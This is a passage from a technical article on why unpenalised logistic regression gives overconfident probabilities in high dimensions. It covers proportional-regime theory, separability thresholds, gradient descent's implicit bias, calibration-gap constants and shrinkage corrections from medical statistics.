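4. If the weights stop changing, they satisfy the condition that defines the MLE. One can check this by setting the update to zero.
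5. Finally, they show that the weights do approach the MLE as the number of rounds grows. The MLE therefore has inflation α⋆ and noise σ⋆ too.

Zhao and colleagues mention a second rigorous route, which replaces the fitting problem with a simpler optimisation problem that has the same limit.

### Why only κ and γ matter

The three equations depend on the individual coefficients only through γ, so it makes no difference whether 200 features have large effects or 800 have small ones, as long as γ is the same. This is because a rotation can turn any vector w⋆ into any other vector of the same length without changing the distribution of independent Gaussian features.

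Applying the theory requires estimating only one unknown number, the signal strength γ. The fitted scores have standard deviation R, not γ, so γ can't be estimated directly from them. Sur and Candès instead use a method called ProbeFrontier, which draws random subsamples of decreasing size from the training data and checks whether each is separable. Smaller subsamples have a higher ratio of features to samples, so at some size about half of them become separable. The ratio at that point identifies γ, because a stronger signal makes data separable at a lower ratio.

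In 6,000 simulated datasets with κ = 0.1 and a true γ of 2.236, the estimates of γ averaged 2.277. The resulting estimates of α⋆ averaged 1.1698, compared with the correct value of 1.1678. For the dataset with κ = 0.2, the method estimated α⋆ as 1.511, compared with the correct value of 1.499.

### Correlated features

Zhao and colleagues extended the theory to Gaussian features with any covariance matrix Σ of full rank, and the extension needs little new machinery. Factor the matrix as Σ = LLᵀ. A correlated input can then be written as x = Lz, where z has independent entries, and its score is

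w·x = (Lᵀw)·z

The logistic loss depends on the inputs only through the scores, so fitting weights w to the correlated features is equivalent to fitting weights Lᵀw to independent ones. If ŵ is the MLE of the first problem, Lᵀŵ is the MLE of the second. The length of Lᵀw is √(wᵀΣw), the length of w measured through Σ. R and θ therefore have the same limits as before, and so does the calibration gap. Correlation can change γ, but it has no further effect on calibration once κ and γ are fixed.

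Correlation between features changes the noise in the individual coefficients but not their inflation factor, which is still α⋆ for all of them. The noise in coefficient j is inversely proportional to τⱼ, the standard deviation of feature j given all the others. For example, if the features form a sequence, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with its neighbours, 0.64 with the features two places away and so on, then τⱼ is 0.47 for every feature except the two at the ends. Their coefficients are about 2.1 times as noisy as they would be with independent features. But the errors in neighbouring coefficients largely cancel when the model adds up the score, so a 90% prediction is as reliable as it would be with independent features. Very uncertain coefficients are therefore not in themselves a sign of worse calibration.

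Zhao and colleagues tested the theory by using the formula for the noise to construct 95% confidence intervals for the coefficients, with 4,000 samples, 800 features and γ² = 5. They tried four correlation structures, including the one just described, with 100,000 datasets for each. On average, the intervals contained between 94.8% and 94.9% of the true coefficients. In another experiment, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring features, they tested a feature with no effect on the labels. The textbook test at the 5% level gave a false positive in 10.7% of datasets, compared with 5.2% for the corrected test, which used estimates of γ and τⱼ from the data.

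### Results for finite samples

All of these limits hold γ fixed while n and d grow. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, point out a weakness of this approach. If the theory needed, say, many more than e^γ samples to be accurate, nobody could tell from the limit, since any fixed γ satisfies that condition eventually. They proved bounds that hold for every n, d and γ. For Gaussian features and γ of at least e ≈ 2.72, if n is at least a constant times γd, then with high probability the MLE exists and

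error in direction ≤ C √(d / (γn))

error in length ≤ C √(γ³d / n)

The error in direction is the distance between the fitted and true weights after scaling both to length 1. A stronger signal makes the direction easier to estimate, because the labels follow it more closely. But it makes the length γ harder to estimate, because inputs far from the decision boundary have nearly certain labels whether γ is 5 or 6, and only the few inputs near the boundary carry information about the length. The theorem is general, but it does not specify the value of the constant C. Chardon and colleagues therefore regard their bounds as a complement to the proportional theory, which is exact but holds only in the limit.

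The bound on length treats all error alike and does not reveal whether the fit tends to be too long or too short. Chen and Mazumdar improved it by separating two parts. Up to logarithmic factors, the error in length is at most of order

√(γ³/n) + γ²d/n

No estimator can avoid the first part, which is ordinary random error and does not depend on the number of features. The second part grows with d, and they conjecture that it is a systematic excess in the length of the MLE. Their evidence comes from expanding the limit of R for small κ. To first order, the excess R − γ is

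d / (2γ q′(γ) n), where q′(γ) = E[Z² σ′(γZ)]

For γ² = 5 this is about 4.5κ. The first-order formula then predicts a length of 2.68 at κ = 0.1 and 3.13 at κ = 0.2, while the three equations give 2.82 and 3.97. It is fairly accurate at ten samples per feature but poor at five.

The formula works well at lower ratios. In simulations with γ = 5, Chen and Mazumdar increased n from 4,000 to 64,000 and d from 166 to about 1,150, so that κ fell from 0.04 to 0.02. The average excess over 100 trials stayed close to the formula throughout. No one has yet proved that the MLE must be too long by this order in finite samples.

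The formula also shows roughly when the systematic excess starts to matter. With 4,000 samples and γ² = 5, the textbook standard deviation of the fitted length is about 0.07. The excess reaches that size at about 63 features (κ = 0.016, or more than 60 samples per feature). With fewer features, a particular fit may be too long or too short by chance, but with more, most fits are too long.

In textbook theory, twice the difference between the training loss of the true weights and that of the MLE follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. This approximation also fails well before d is a sizeable fraction of n. Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* that, for Gaussian features and coin-flip labels, it is valid only if d^(3/2)/n goes to zero. With 800 features, d^(3/2) is about 22,600, so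 even 22,600 samples, or 28 per feature, would not be enough to rely on it. However, with Gaussian features and n at least of order d, the difference in loss is at most of order d with high probability, however strong the signal.

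## The view that separable training data causes overconfidence

The formulas above apply when the MLE exists. It does not exist when the training data are separable, because scaling up weights that separate the data always lowers the training loss. The most common explanation of overconfidence starts from this case. Once the model classifies every training sample correctly, higher confidence lowers the loss on all of them, so its confidence keeps growing for as long as training continues. Its confidence also grows on new inputs, some of which it gets wrong.

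This explanation became popular through research on neural networks. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues observed that once a network classifies almost all of its training samples correctly, raising its confidence lowers the loss further. They found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks but said they could not claim causality. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), Mukhoti and colleagues gave the mathematical reason, which is that the loss reaches its minimum only when every training label gets probability 1, and this would take infinitely large weights. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) treats overconfidence, overfitting and surplus parameters as closely linked.

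### Why the MLE does not exist

The signed score of a training sample is its score if the label is 1, and minus its score if the label is 0. It is positive when the model classifies the sample correctly, and the sample's loss is log(1 + e^(−signed score)). If a weight vector makes every signed score positive, scaling it up brings the training loss as close to zero as we like. No finite weights make the loss exactly zero, so it has no minimum.

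When the two classes overlap, every direction for the coefficients misclassifies at least one sample. That sample's loss grows without bound as the coefficients move in that direction, so the minimum lies at a finite point. Candès and Sur cite a 1984 theorem by Albert and Anderson that the MLE exists exactly when the data overlap in this sense.

The theorem also covers an intermediate case. Suppose that five patients in a large study have a rare symptom and all five are ill. Raising the weight of the symptom lowers the loss on these five patients and leaves the loss on everyone else unchanged, so again there is no MLE, even if the other patients overlap. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) showed in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* that gradient descent on such data increases the weight of the symptom without bound, while the other weights settle at the values that best fit the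 remaining patients. The predicted probability of illness for anyone with the symptom therefore approaches 1, on the evidence of five cases. With Gaussian features this case has probability zero, so the data either overlap or are separable.

### When data become separable

When labels are coin flips, Cover's counting argument shows that the probability that n samples with d features are separable equals the probability of fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With many samples, this probability drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as n passes about 2d, so the threshold is κ = 1/2.

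Candès and Sur extended the result to labels that depend on the features. Let X be a standard normal variable, the true score divided by γ, and let V be X if the label is 1 and −X if it is 0. For balanced labels and Gaussian features, the threshold is

**κ_sep(γ) = min over t of E[(Z − tV)₊²]**

where Z is an independent standard normal variable and (a)₊ is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. As n grows, the probability that the MLE exists tends to 1 if κ is below the threshold and to 0 if κ is above it.

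The formula comes from a geometric argument. We can rotate the features so that only the first one affects the labels, and flip the sign of every sample with label 0. Separating the data then means making all n scores positive. The other d − 1 features are noise, and the score vectors they can produce form a random subspace of n-dimensional space. The data are separable if this subspace contains a vector that becomes all-positive when some multiple of the first feature is added to it. Such vectors form a cone, and a random subspace almost always meets a cone once its dimension exceeds the expected squared distance of a standard Gaussian vector from the cone. The expectation in the formula is this expected squared distance divided by n.

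With no signal, V is itself a standard normal variable, the expectation is (1 + t²)/2, and the minimum is 1/2 at t = 0, which is Cover's result. With an infinitely strong signal V is never negative, a large t brings the expectation down to zero, and the data are separable at any ratio. Between these extremes the formula gives:

| Signal strength γ | Labels that even w⋆ gets wrong | Threshold κ | Samples per feature at the threshold |
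|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 2.24 | 21% | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.19 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.10 | 10.1 |

Training data can be separable even with well over twice as many samples as features. When the labels are very predictable, even ten samples per feature may not prevent separability. In these cases, the weight vector that separates the training data still misclassifies some new inputs.

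Unbalanced labels lower the threshold as well. If the features carry no information and 90% of the labels are 1, the threshold for a model with an intercept is 0.255. Candès and Sur simulated this case with 4,000 samples, 50 times at each ratio. The MLE existed every time for κ below 0.24 and never for κ above 0.28. The transition is sharp because its width shrinks like 1/√n. As with R and θ, correlations between the features don't affect the threshold once κ and γ are fixed.

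### How fast the weights grow

Without a minimum to converge to, the fitted weights depend on how long training runs. To see how they grow, fix a direction that separates the data, and let m be its margin, the distance from the hyperplane to the closest training sample. When the weights have length R, the closest sample has a signed score of mR. The loss is then roughly e^(−mR), since the samples further away contribute much less, and its slope with respect to R is −m e^(−mR). Gradient descent moves down the slope, so

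dR/dt = m e^(−mR), which gives R = log(1 + m²t) / m

Under gradient descent, the weights grow without bound, but only like the logarithm of training time, because the gradient shrinks as the model fits the data better. Late in training, doubling the length of the weight vector takes roughly the square of the number of steps already taken.

In reality the direction changes during training too. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that with a small enough step size

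w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training sample a signed score of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the fitted direction converges to the direction of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin direction, the one whose hyperplane stays as far as possible from the closest training samples. The length of ŵ is 1/m, which agrees with the calculation above. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the logarithmic growth to any constant step size.

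The weights approach the maximum-margin direction because each sample contributes to the gradient in proportion to its residual, which for a large signed score is about e^(−signed score). As the weights grow, the samples with the smallest signed scores come to dominate the gradient exponentially. In the end the weights are a combination, with positive coefficients, of only the samples closest to the hyperplane, which is the condition that characterises the maximum-margin solution. The final direction does not depend on the starting point, but it does depend on the algorithm. Soudry and colleagues show an example in which the popular optimiser Adam separates the data but ends up in a different direction.

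The error in the direction of the weights shrinks only like 1/log t, while the training loss falls like 1/t, so the direction may still be improving long after the training loss has become negligible. On new data, the classification error can therefore keep falling while the log loss rises, because the loss on inputs that the model still gets wrong increases as the weights grow. Soudry and colleagues saw this in an image classifier whose validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% between epochs 50 and 4,000 while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They argue that the rising loss does not mean that the model is getting worse, and they recommend using the error rate to decide when to stop training. That is reasonable advice for someone who needs only the classifications, but it sacrifices the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

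### How far the final direction is from the true weights

*The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) derives the proportional limit of the maximum-margin direction for Gaussian features. Above the separability threshold, the angle between this direction and w⋆ converges to a constant that depends on κ and on how the labels are generated. In simulations with 800 independent features, the test error (the share of new inputs the classifier gets wrong) agreed closely with the theory.

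For independent features and a fixed signal strength, the test error rises steadily with κ and approaches 50% as κ grows to infinity. The margin also rises, even though classical theory would suggest that a larger margin is a sign of a better classifier. It rises here only because extra features make it easier to place the hyperplane far from a limited number of training samples.

Just above the threshold, the test error equals the threshold itself. Montanari and colleagues' equations imply that the minimising t in the threshold formula is the cotangent of the angle between the fitted and true directions. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to t is zero, so E[(Z − tV)₊V] = 0 and the threshold equals E[(Z − tV)₊Z]. Integration by parts shows that this expectation is the probability that Z exceeds tV, which is the probability of misclassifying a new input.

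For γ² = 5, the signal strength used in most of the earlier examples, the threshold is κ = 0.326. A classifier trained to convergence on barely separable data is 49 degrees away from w⋆ and misclassifies 32.6% of new inputs, compared with 20.5% for w⋆. With as many features as samples (κ = 1), solving the same equations gives an angle of about 61 degrees, a test error of 37.3% and a margin of 0.64. Each tenfold increase in training time eventually adds log(10)/0.64, or about 3.6, to the length of the weights, compared with a true length of 2.24.

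Gradient descent finds a better direction than most of those that separate the training data. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied directions chosen at random from all those that classify every training sample correctly. They proved that when there are many more features than samples, all but an exponentially small fraction of these directions make nearly the same angle with w⋆, and the cosine of that angle is at most of order n/d. For γ = 1 and ten features per sample, their equations give an angle of about 88 degrees, while the maximum-margin direction is at about 83. In their simulations with 3,000 features, gradient descent did clearly better than the typical separating direction at every ratio they tested, from 0.01 samples per feature up to one. Classifying the whole training set correctly is therefore very weak evidence that a model's direction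 is close to w⋆.

### The calibration gap in the limit

We can now let the length R go to infinity in the formula for the calibration gap,

p − E[σ((γ cos θ / R)·σ⁻¹(p) + γ sin θ·Z)]

The first term inside σ vanishes. The second is symmetric around zero, so the average of σ is exactly one half, whatever the angle and the signal strength. At every fixed level p,

**calibration gap → p − 1/2**

When the weight vector is very long, the model's confidence is 90% or less only for inputs almost exactly on the decision boundary, where the two labels are equally likely.

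This sounds like the worst possible result, but few inputs receive such predictions. Here are the numbers for γ² = 5 and κ = 1, with the weights already pointing in their final direction:

| Fitted length R | True frequency of label 1 when the prediction is 90% | Predictions between 10% and 90% | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 34% | 89.5% | 62.7% |
| 20 | 52% | 9% | 97.2% | 62.7% |
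| 100 | 50% | 2% | 99.4% | 62.7% |

Confidence here means the probability that the model assigns to its predicted label. Almost all predicted probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, but only 62.7% of the predicted labels are correct. The calibration error therefore approaches the test error, which is 37.3% in this case. Both errors would be small for a separable problem with very predictable labels, so separability leads to serious overconfidence only when the model still makes a fair number of mistakes on new inputs.

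Clarté and colleagues checked the limiting gap for unpenalised logistic regression at p = 0.75, using simulations with 300 features, probit labels and a high noise level of τ = 2. With few samples per feature, the gap was 0.25, exactly p − 1/2. It began to fall at about 2.4 samples per feature, which they identify as the point where the data stop being separable. Montanari and colleagues' version of the threshold formula, which allows probit labels, gives about 2.2. The difference may arise because just past the threshold the MLE exists, but its norm is still so large that the gap is barely below 0.25.

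Wu and colleagues proved a more general result about the end of training. It applies to any sequence of weight vectors whose length goes to infinity while the direction converges, which includes gradient descent on separable data. With Gaussian features and labels from a logistic model,

- the expected log loss on new inputs goes to infinity
- the probability error stays above e^(−Cγ) in the limit, where C is a constant greater than 1.

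The loss diverges because every confident mistake adds a loss proportional to the length of the weights, and with noisy labels there are always some mistakes. The bound on the probability error holds for every direction, even the true one. If the weights pointed along w⋆ with γ² = 5, predictions of 0 and 1 would still have a probability error of 0.064, because the true probabilities lie in between. In the maximum-margin direction at κ = 1, the error approaches 0.23. Predicting 50% for every input would give an error of 0.11, so at the end of training the model's probabilities are less accurate than this constant prediction, even though the model classifies 62.7% of inputs correctly.

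The bound necessarily weakens as γ grows, because most true probabilities are close to 0 or 1 when the signal is very strong. Wu and colleagues present the theorem as an argument against training to convergence and prove that gradient descent does much better if it stops early.

### Overconfidence before the data are separable

The main objection to this explanation is that overconfidence occurs at ratios well below the point where the data become separable, as Bai and colleagues proved for small ratios. In the earlier example with γ² = 5 and κ = 0.2, a 90% prediction is right only 69% of the time, even though κ is well below the separability threshold of 0.326. The MLE exists there, so the mechanism that Mukhoti and colleagues describe does not apply.

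A defender of the explanation can reply that overconfidence is much milder below the threshold. At κ = 0.2, average confidence exceeds accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Just above the threshold, the difference tends to 33 points as training continues, and predictions made with 90% confidence end up correct only about half the time. If a model gives probabilities of 0.9999 to inputs it often gets wrong, there is good reason to suspect that the training data are separable, which can be checked directly with a linear program.

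The reply is right about the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that separability is the general cause. The MLE is already too long at κ = 0.1, and its length goes to infinity as κ approaches the threshold. Some other mechanism must cause the excess length below the threshold, though separability does explain why the weights have no upper limit above it.

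## The view that estimation error alone is enough, even in a correct model

Bai and colleagues attribute the overconfidence below the separability threshold to ordinary estimation error. Each of the many weights is slightly wrong, and together these errors are enough to make the probabilities too extreme, even with a hundred samples per feature.

### The theorem

Their main theorem rests on four assumptions:

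- The features are independent standard Gaussians, and there is no intercept.
- The labels come from a logistic model whose true weights have a fixed length γ.
- The fit minimises the logistic loss with no penalty.
- n and d grow together, and their ratio κ is at most some positive κ₀, which depends on γ.

Under these assumptions, the calibration gap at every level p between one half and 1 converges to a positive number, so the fit is overconfident at every such level. For small κ, this number is close to C_p·κ, where C_p is a positive constant that depends on p and γ, so halving the ratio of features to samples roughly halves the gap.

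A corollary is that the calibration error also converges, to a limit close to C·κ for small κ. An earlier bound by Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, which applies to any classifier, implied only that the calibration error is at most of order √κ. The difference is large when data are plentiful. Going from 20 samples per feature to 2,000 reduces √κ by a factor of 10 and κ by a factor of 100. The earlier bound also did not determine whether the errors were towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

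### Deriving the constant

The constant C_p comes from the formula for the calibration gap. A prediction p corresponds to the fitted score s = σ⁻¹(p). Among inputs with this fitted score, the true score has mean (γ cos θ / R)·s and standard deviation γ sin θ. With no estimation error, the multiplier γ cos θ / R would be 1 and the standard deviation would be 0, so we need to know how far a small κ moves them from these values.

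The inflation factor α⋆ and the noise level σ⋆ solve the system of three equations given earlier, which has no closed-form solution. Bai and colleagues' main technical step was to prove that the solution changes smoothly as κ moves away from zero, so that for small κ

α⋆ ≈ 1 + aκ and σ⋆² ≈ v

For logistic labels, the constants are

v = 1 / E[σ′(γZ)]

a = (v / 2γ²) · (E[σ′(γZ)] / E[Z²σ′(γZ)] − 1)

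where Z is standard normal and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. v is just the textbook variance of a coefficient. Inserting both approximations into R² = α⋆²γ² + κσ⋆² and cos θ = α⋆γ/R gives

multiplier ≈ 1 − (a + v/γ²)κ

variance of hidden variation ≈ vκ

Both changes are proportional to κ. The true score of an input with fitted score s is therefore about

s − (a + v/γ²)sκ + √(vκ)·Z

The last step is to average σ over Z. A second-order Taylor expansion around s is enough, since the remaining terms shrink faster than κ. The linear term in Z averages to zero and the quadratic term leaves ½σ″(s)vκ, where σ″ measures the curvature of the logistic function. Subtracting the result from p gives

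**C_p = sσ′(s)(a + v/γ²) − ½σ″(s)v**

Substituting for a shows that

a + v/γ² = (v / 2γ²) · (1 + E[σ′(γZ)] / E[Z²σ′(γZ)])

which is always positive because σ′ is. For positive s, the logistic function bends downwards, so σ″(s) is negative and the second part of C_p also adds to the gap. That proves the theorem's claim about the sign.

### A worked example

For γ = 1, numerical integration gives E[σ′(Z)] = 0.2066 and E[Z²σ′(Z)] = 0.1442. Hence v = 4.84 and a = 1.05. At p = 0.9 the fitted score is 2.197, the slope of the logistic function is 0.09 and its curvature is −0.072. Then

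C = 2.197 × 0.09 × (1.05 + 4.84) + ½ × 0.072 × 4.84 ≈ 1.34

A 90% prediction is about 7 percentage points too high with 20 samples per feature (κ = 0.05) and about 1.3 points too high with 100 samples per feature.

The inflation of the coefficients contributes only 0.21 of the 1.34. Noise contributes the other 1.13, of which 0.96 comes from its effect on the multiplier and 0.17 from the curvature of the logistic function. The 0.96 is the exam-marks effect again, in which inputs with high fitted scores tend to be those for which the noise happened to be positive.

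This split is the best argument for the view. Suppose an estimator had no inflation, so that no coefficient was too large on average. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimators, its noise could not be lower than v to first order. Plugging its weights into the logistic function would still give C = 1.13, so nearly all of the overconfidence in this example would remain.

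The constant varies with the prediction and the signal strength:

| Predicted probability | C_p for γ = 1 | C_p for γ² = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 1.34 | 0.79 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Average over new inputs | 0.96 | 0.61 |

The last row gives the constant in the corollary. At γ = 1 and κ = 0.05, it implies a calibration error of about 4.8 percentage points. The constants are larger for the weaker signal because noise makes up a larger share of the fitted score.

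They are only first-order approximations, and they fail sooner when the signal is strong. For γ² = 5, the full theory gives a gap at the 90% level of 9.5 points for κ = 0.1 and 20.6 points for κ = 0.2, while the linear formula gives 7.9 and 15.8. The linear formula is much less accurate at the 99% level, where it gives 1.6 and 3.2 points instead of 3.4 and 13.8. I would use C_p to understand where the gap comes from, and the three equations to calculate it.

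### Simulations

Bai and colleagues tested the theorem with 100 features, a signal strength of γ = 1 and training sets of 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 400 samples, so κ ranged from 0.01 to 0.25. For each size, they generated five datasets and ran gradient descent until the gradient of the training loss was almost zero.

The fits were overconfident at all four sizes, and more so at higher ratios. The average calibration curves were almost identical to those predicted by the three equations. This is good evidence that the theory is accurate at realistic sizes, since it assumes infinitely many features and the fits used only 100. The results also weigh against separability as the general cause, because even the smallest training set had a ratio well below the separability threshold, which is κ = 0.44 for γ = 1.

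Clarté and colleagues checked the rate separately by calculating the gap for logistic labels at 10 to 10,000 samples per feature. If the gap is proportional to κ, a log-log plot of the gap against the number of samples per feature should be a line with slope −1. They found slopes between −0.99 and −1.04 at the 75%, 90% and 99% levels.

### The shape of the link function

The link function is the curve that turns the true score into a probability. So far it has been logistic, but Bai and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem for other smooth, increasing curves that are symmetric around a score of zero. They fit each model with a convex loss built from its own link, so that unlimited data would still lead to the true weights. Minimizing this loss is the same as maximum likelihood for the logistic link, but generally not for other links.

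The formula for C_p keeps its form, with the new link in place of σ and a different value of v. Its first part, sσ′(s)(a + v/γ²), is positive for every such link. Only the curvature term can reduce the gap, which leads to two conditions:

- If the link is concave at the score s, meaning that σ″(s) ≤ 0, the fit is overconfident at that level for all sufficiently small κ.
- If E[Qσ″(Q)] > 0, where Q = γZ is the true score, and σ″(s) > 2sσ′(s)/γ², the fit is underconfident at that level for all sufficiently small κ.

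Concavity matters because hidden variation lowers the true frequency where the curve flattens and raises it where the curve steepens. The first part of the second condition means that the fitted coefficients are too small on average. The second part means that the curve steepens fast enough to outweigh the remaining effect of noise on the multiplier.

To show that underconfidence is possible, Bai and colleagues constructed the link

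½ + (z − sin z) / 4π for scores z between −2π and 2π

with a probability of 0 below this range and 1 above it. (The proof uses a slightly smoothed version.) This curve is almost flat at zero and gets steeper until z = π. With γ = 1, the conditions for underconfidence hold for scores up to 0.96, which correspond to predictions between 50% and 51.1%. In simulations, the fit was indeed underconfident between about 50% and 51%.

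The example is strange because its labels are close to coin flips. At this signal strength, about 95% of inputs have true probabilities between 42% and 58%. The same curve is concave for predictions above 75%, so the theorem guarantees overconfidence there. No link of this kind can produce underconfidence at every level, because an increasing curve that can't exceed 1 has to flatten somewhere. The logistic and probit curves are concave at every positive score. The example disproves the claim that estimation error always causes overconfidence, but it gives little reason to expect underconfidence from the links people use.

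### The same effect in quantile regression

If estimation error causes overconfidence, it should also make other kinds of model overconfident. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, found this in quantile regression, which estimates a bound that the outcome should stay below with a chosen probability. For example, a hospital might estimate the length of stay that 90% of patients with given features will not exceed.

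They assumed Gaussian features and a correct linear model. In the proportional regime with small κ, a bound with a target level τ above one half covers a fraction of new outcomes close to

τ − (τ − ½)κ

With ten samples per feature, a 90% bound covers only about 86% of outcomes. To first order, this coverage does not depend on the shape of the noise in the outcomes.

Error in the model's intercept can make the bound too high or too low, depending on the noise, but error in the weights always reduces coverage. They proved this for a broader class of data distributions too. Errors in the weights add variation to the distance between the outcome and the bound, and the bound isn't adjusted for it. Hidden variation plays a similar role in logistic regression.

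Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, saw the same pattern in simulations with 300 samples and a 90% coverage target. Coverage was right with one feature and visibly too low with 15 or 30. With 90 features, the bound failed more than twice as often as it should. The formula predicts a 22% failure rate for 90 features, although κ = 0.3 is not especially small.

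Quantile regression also has a counterpart to the separable case. When there are many more features than samples and the noise is symmetric, gradient descent ends at weights that fit every training outcome exactly, and coverage is close to one half whatever the target. Similarly, when logistic weights grow without bound, the true frequency at every fixed predicted probability tends to one half. In both models, overconfidence starts well before the model can fit its training data perfectly.

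### Why textbook theory gives no preferred sign

The theorem seems to contradict the textbook limit, but the two results describe different balances between random error and systematic error.

A lemma in *Calibration Matters* (2022), a paper on advertising recommendations, states that with d fixed, the random error in the weights is of order 1/√n, while their bias is only of order 1/n. As n grows, the bias becomes negligible compared with the random error, and the probability that the gap is positive approaches one half. In the proportional regime, d/n stays fixed, so the systematic part of the gap, which is of order d/n, does not shrink, while the random part still shrinks like 1/√n.

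We can estimate where one takes over from the other. For γ = 1, the fitted length has a textbook standard deviation of about 2.63/√n. At the 90% level, this produces a standard deviation of about 0.52/√n in the gap. The systematic part is 1.34d/n, so the two are equal when d is about 0.39√n. Here are rough values for 10,000 samples, where the standard deviation is about half a percentage point:

| Features | Samples per feature | Systematic gap at 90% | Chance that the fit is overconfident at 90% |
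|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.07 points | 55% |
| 20 | 500 | 0.27 points | 70% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.34 points | 99% |

With five features, the textbook description is right, and the gap is too small to matter. With 100 features, nearly every training set gives an overconfident fit. The number of features needed for this grows only like √n, so a dataset can have many samples per feature and still have a gap with a predictable sign.

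### When the link is wrong

The theorem assumes that the labels follow a logistic curve, in which case the gap disappears as κ goes to zero. For the probit labels that Clarté and colleagues studied, some of the gap remains. With high noise (τ = 2), the gap at the 75% level settles near 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point.

That floor is tiny. By the first-order formula, the gap from estimation error alone would be this small only at well over a thousand samples per feature. But the floor is higher when the labels are more predictable. At τ = 0.5, Clarté and colleagues' formula gives a remaining gap of about 1.7 points at the 75% level and 0.7 points at the 90% level. At the 99% level it is −0.5 points, so with enough data the fit is underconfident there. The gap at that level changes sign at around 50 samples per feature, well within the range of real datasets.

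Estimation error is therefore not the only cause of overconfidence when the model is wrong. Clarté and colleagues expect some mismatch between the true and fitted curves in most real data, so they don't expect the gap to vanish in practice.

### Larger ratios

The theorem covers only ratios up to κ₀, whose value Bai and colleagues do not give. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, still describe the result as holding for small positive ratios. The restriction seems to come from the proof, which expands the solution around κ = 0.

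There is a simple reason to expect the same sign at larger ratios. The multiplier can be written as

1 / (α⋆ + κσ⋆² / (α⋆γ²))

If the inflation factor α⋆ is at least 1, the multiplier is below 1, so the average true score is closer to zero than the fitted score. Hidden variation then moves the true frequency further towards one half. The fit is therefore overconfident at every level, for any κ at which the MLE exists. For γ² = 5, α⋆ is 1.17 at κ = 0.1 and 1.50 at κ = 0.2, so it is above 1 in both cases. Above the separability threshold, the limiting gap of p − ½ is also positive.

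### Estimation error without overconfidence

The restriction to fits without a penalty is more serious, because it bears on whether estimation error alone is enough to cause overconfidence. The Bayes-optimal predictor, which averages over plausible weight vectors, also gets the direction of the weights wrong, yet it has no calibration gap.

Clarté and colleagues also proved that, in the proportional limit, the average Bayes-optimal prediction over all new inputs to which unpenalised logistic regression gives a 90% probability equals the true frequency of label 1 among them. The Bayes-optimal predictor uses only the training data and knowledge of how such data arise, so comparing its predictions with those of the logistic fit can reveal the fit's overconfidence without any new labels.

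Estimation error thus makes a fit overconfident when its predicted probabilities are computed as if the estimated weights were exact. This happens with unpenalised maximum likelihood, and it would also happen with the hypothetical unbiased estimator with C = 1.13.

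## The view from medical statistics that maximum likelihood overfits

Medical statisticians knew about this overconfidence long before there was a theory of high-dimensional regression, because their datasets often contain few events (patients with the outcome) per predictor. One penile cancer dataset, for example, has nine predictors and 128 patients, with only 25 events. In their account, maximum likelihood overfits such data by fitting chance patterns along with real effects, which makes the coefficients too large and the predicted risks too extreme. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* compared maximum likelihood with several shrinkage methods, which pull the coefficients towards zero, and all the shrinkage methods improved calibration at three and five events per predictor.

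### The calibration slope

The usual measure of overfitting in this field is the calibration slope. To compute it, statisticians fit a second logistic regression to new patients, with the first model's score as its only feature. The slope is the coefficient of that score. A slope of 0.7 means the scores should be 30% closer together, so the predictions are overconfident. On the training data, the slope of the MLE is always 1, because rescaling the fitted scores can't lower the training loss.

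Multiplying the fitted weights by the calibration slope gives them the length that minimises the expected log loss in the fitted direction. That length is almost the same as the calibrating length, so the slope is close to the calibrating length divided by R. For γ² = 5, the slope is about 0.65 at κ = 0.1 and 0.38 at κ = 0.2. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, give 0.9 as the common target and treat values well below 1, such as under 0.85, as a possible sign of substantial overfitting.

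### Shrinkage factors

If the slope is 0.8, multiplying every coefficient by 0.8 and re-estimating the intercept brings it to 1. The difficulty is to find this shrinkage factor without new patients. In 1990 van Houwelingen and le Cessie proposed a formula closely related to earlier work by Copas:

shrinkage factor = 1 − d / LR

LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, twice the difference in log-likelihood between the fitted model and one with only an intercept. Each useless feature raises it by about one on average, so d/LR is roughly the share of the model's apparent success that is due to chance.

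We can check this formula against the proportional theory. For small κ, the fitted length R exceeds γ by about κ/(2γq′(γ)), where q′(γ) = E[Z²σ′(γZ)] as before. Expanding the loss-minimising length in the same way shows that it falls short of γ by the same amount. The true length is therefore halfway between the two, and

**calibration slope ≈ 1 − κ / (γ²q′(γ))**

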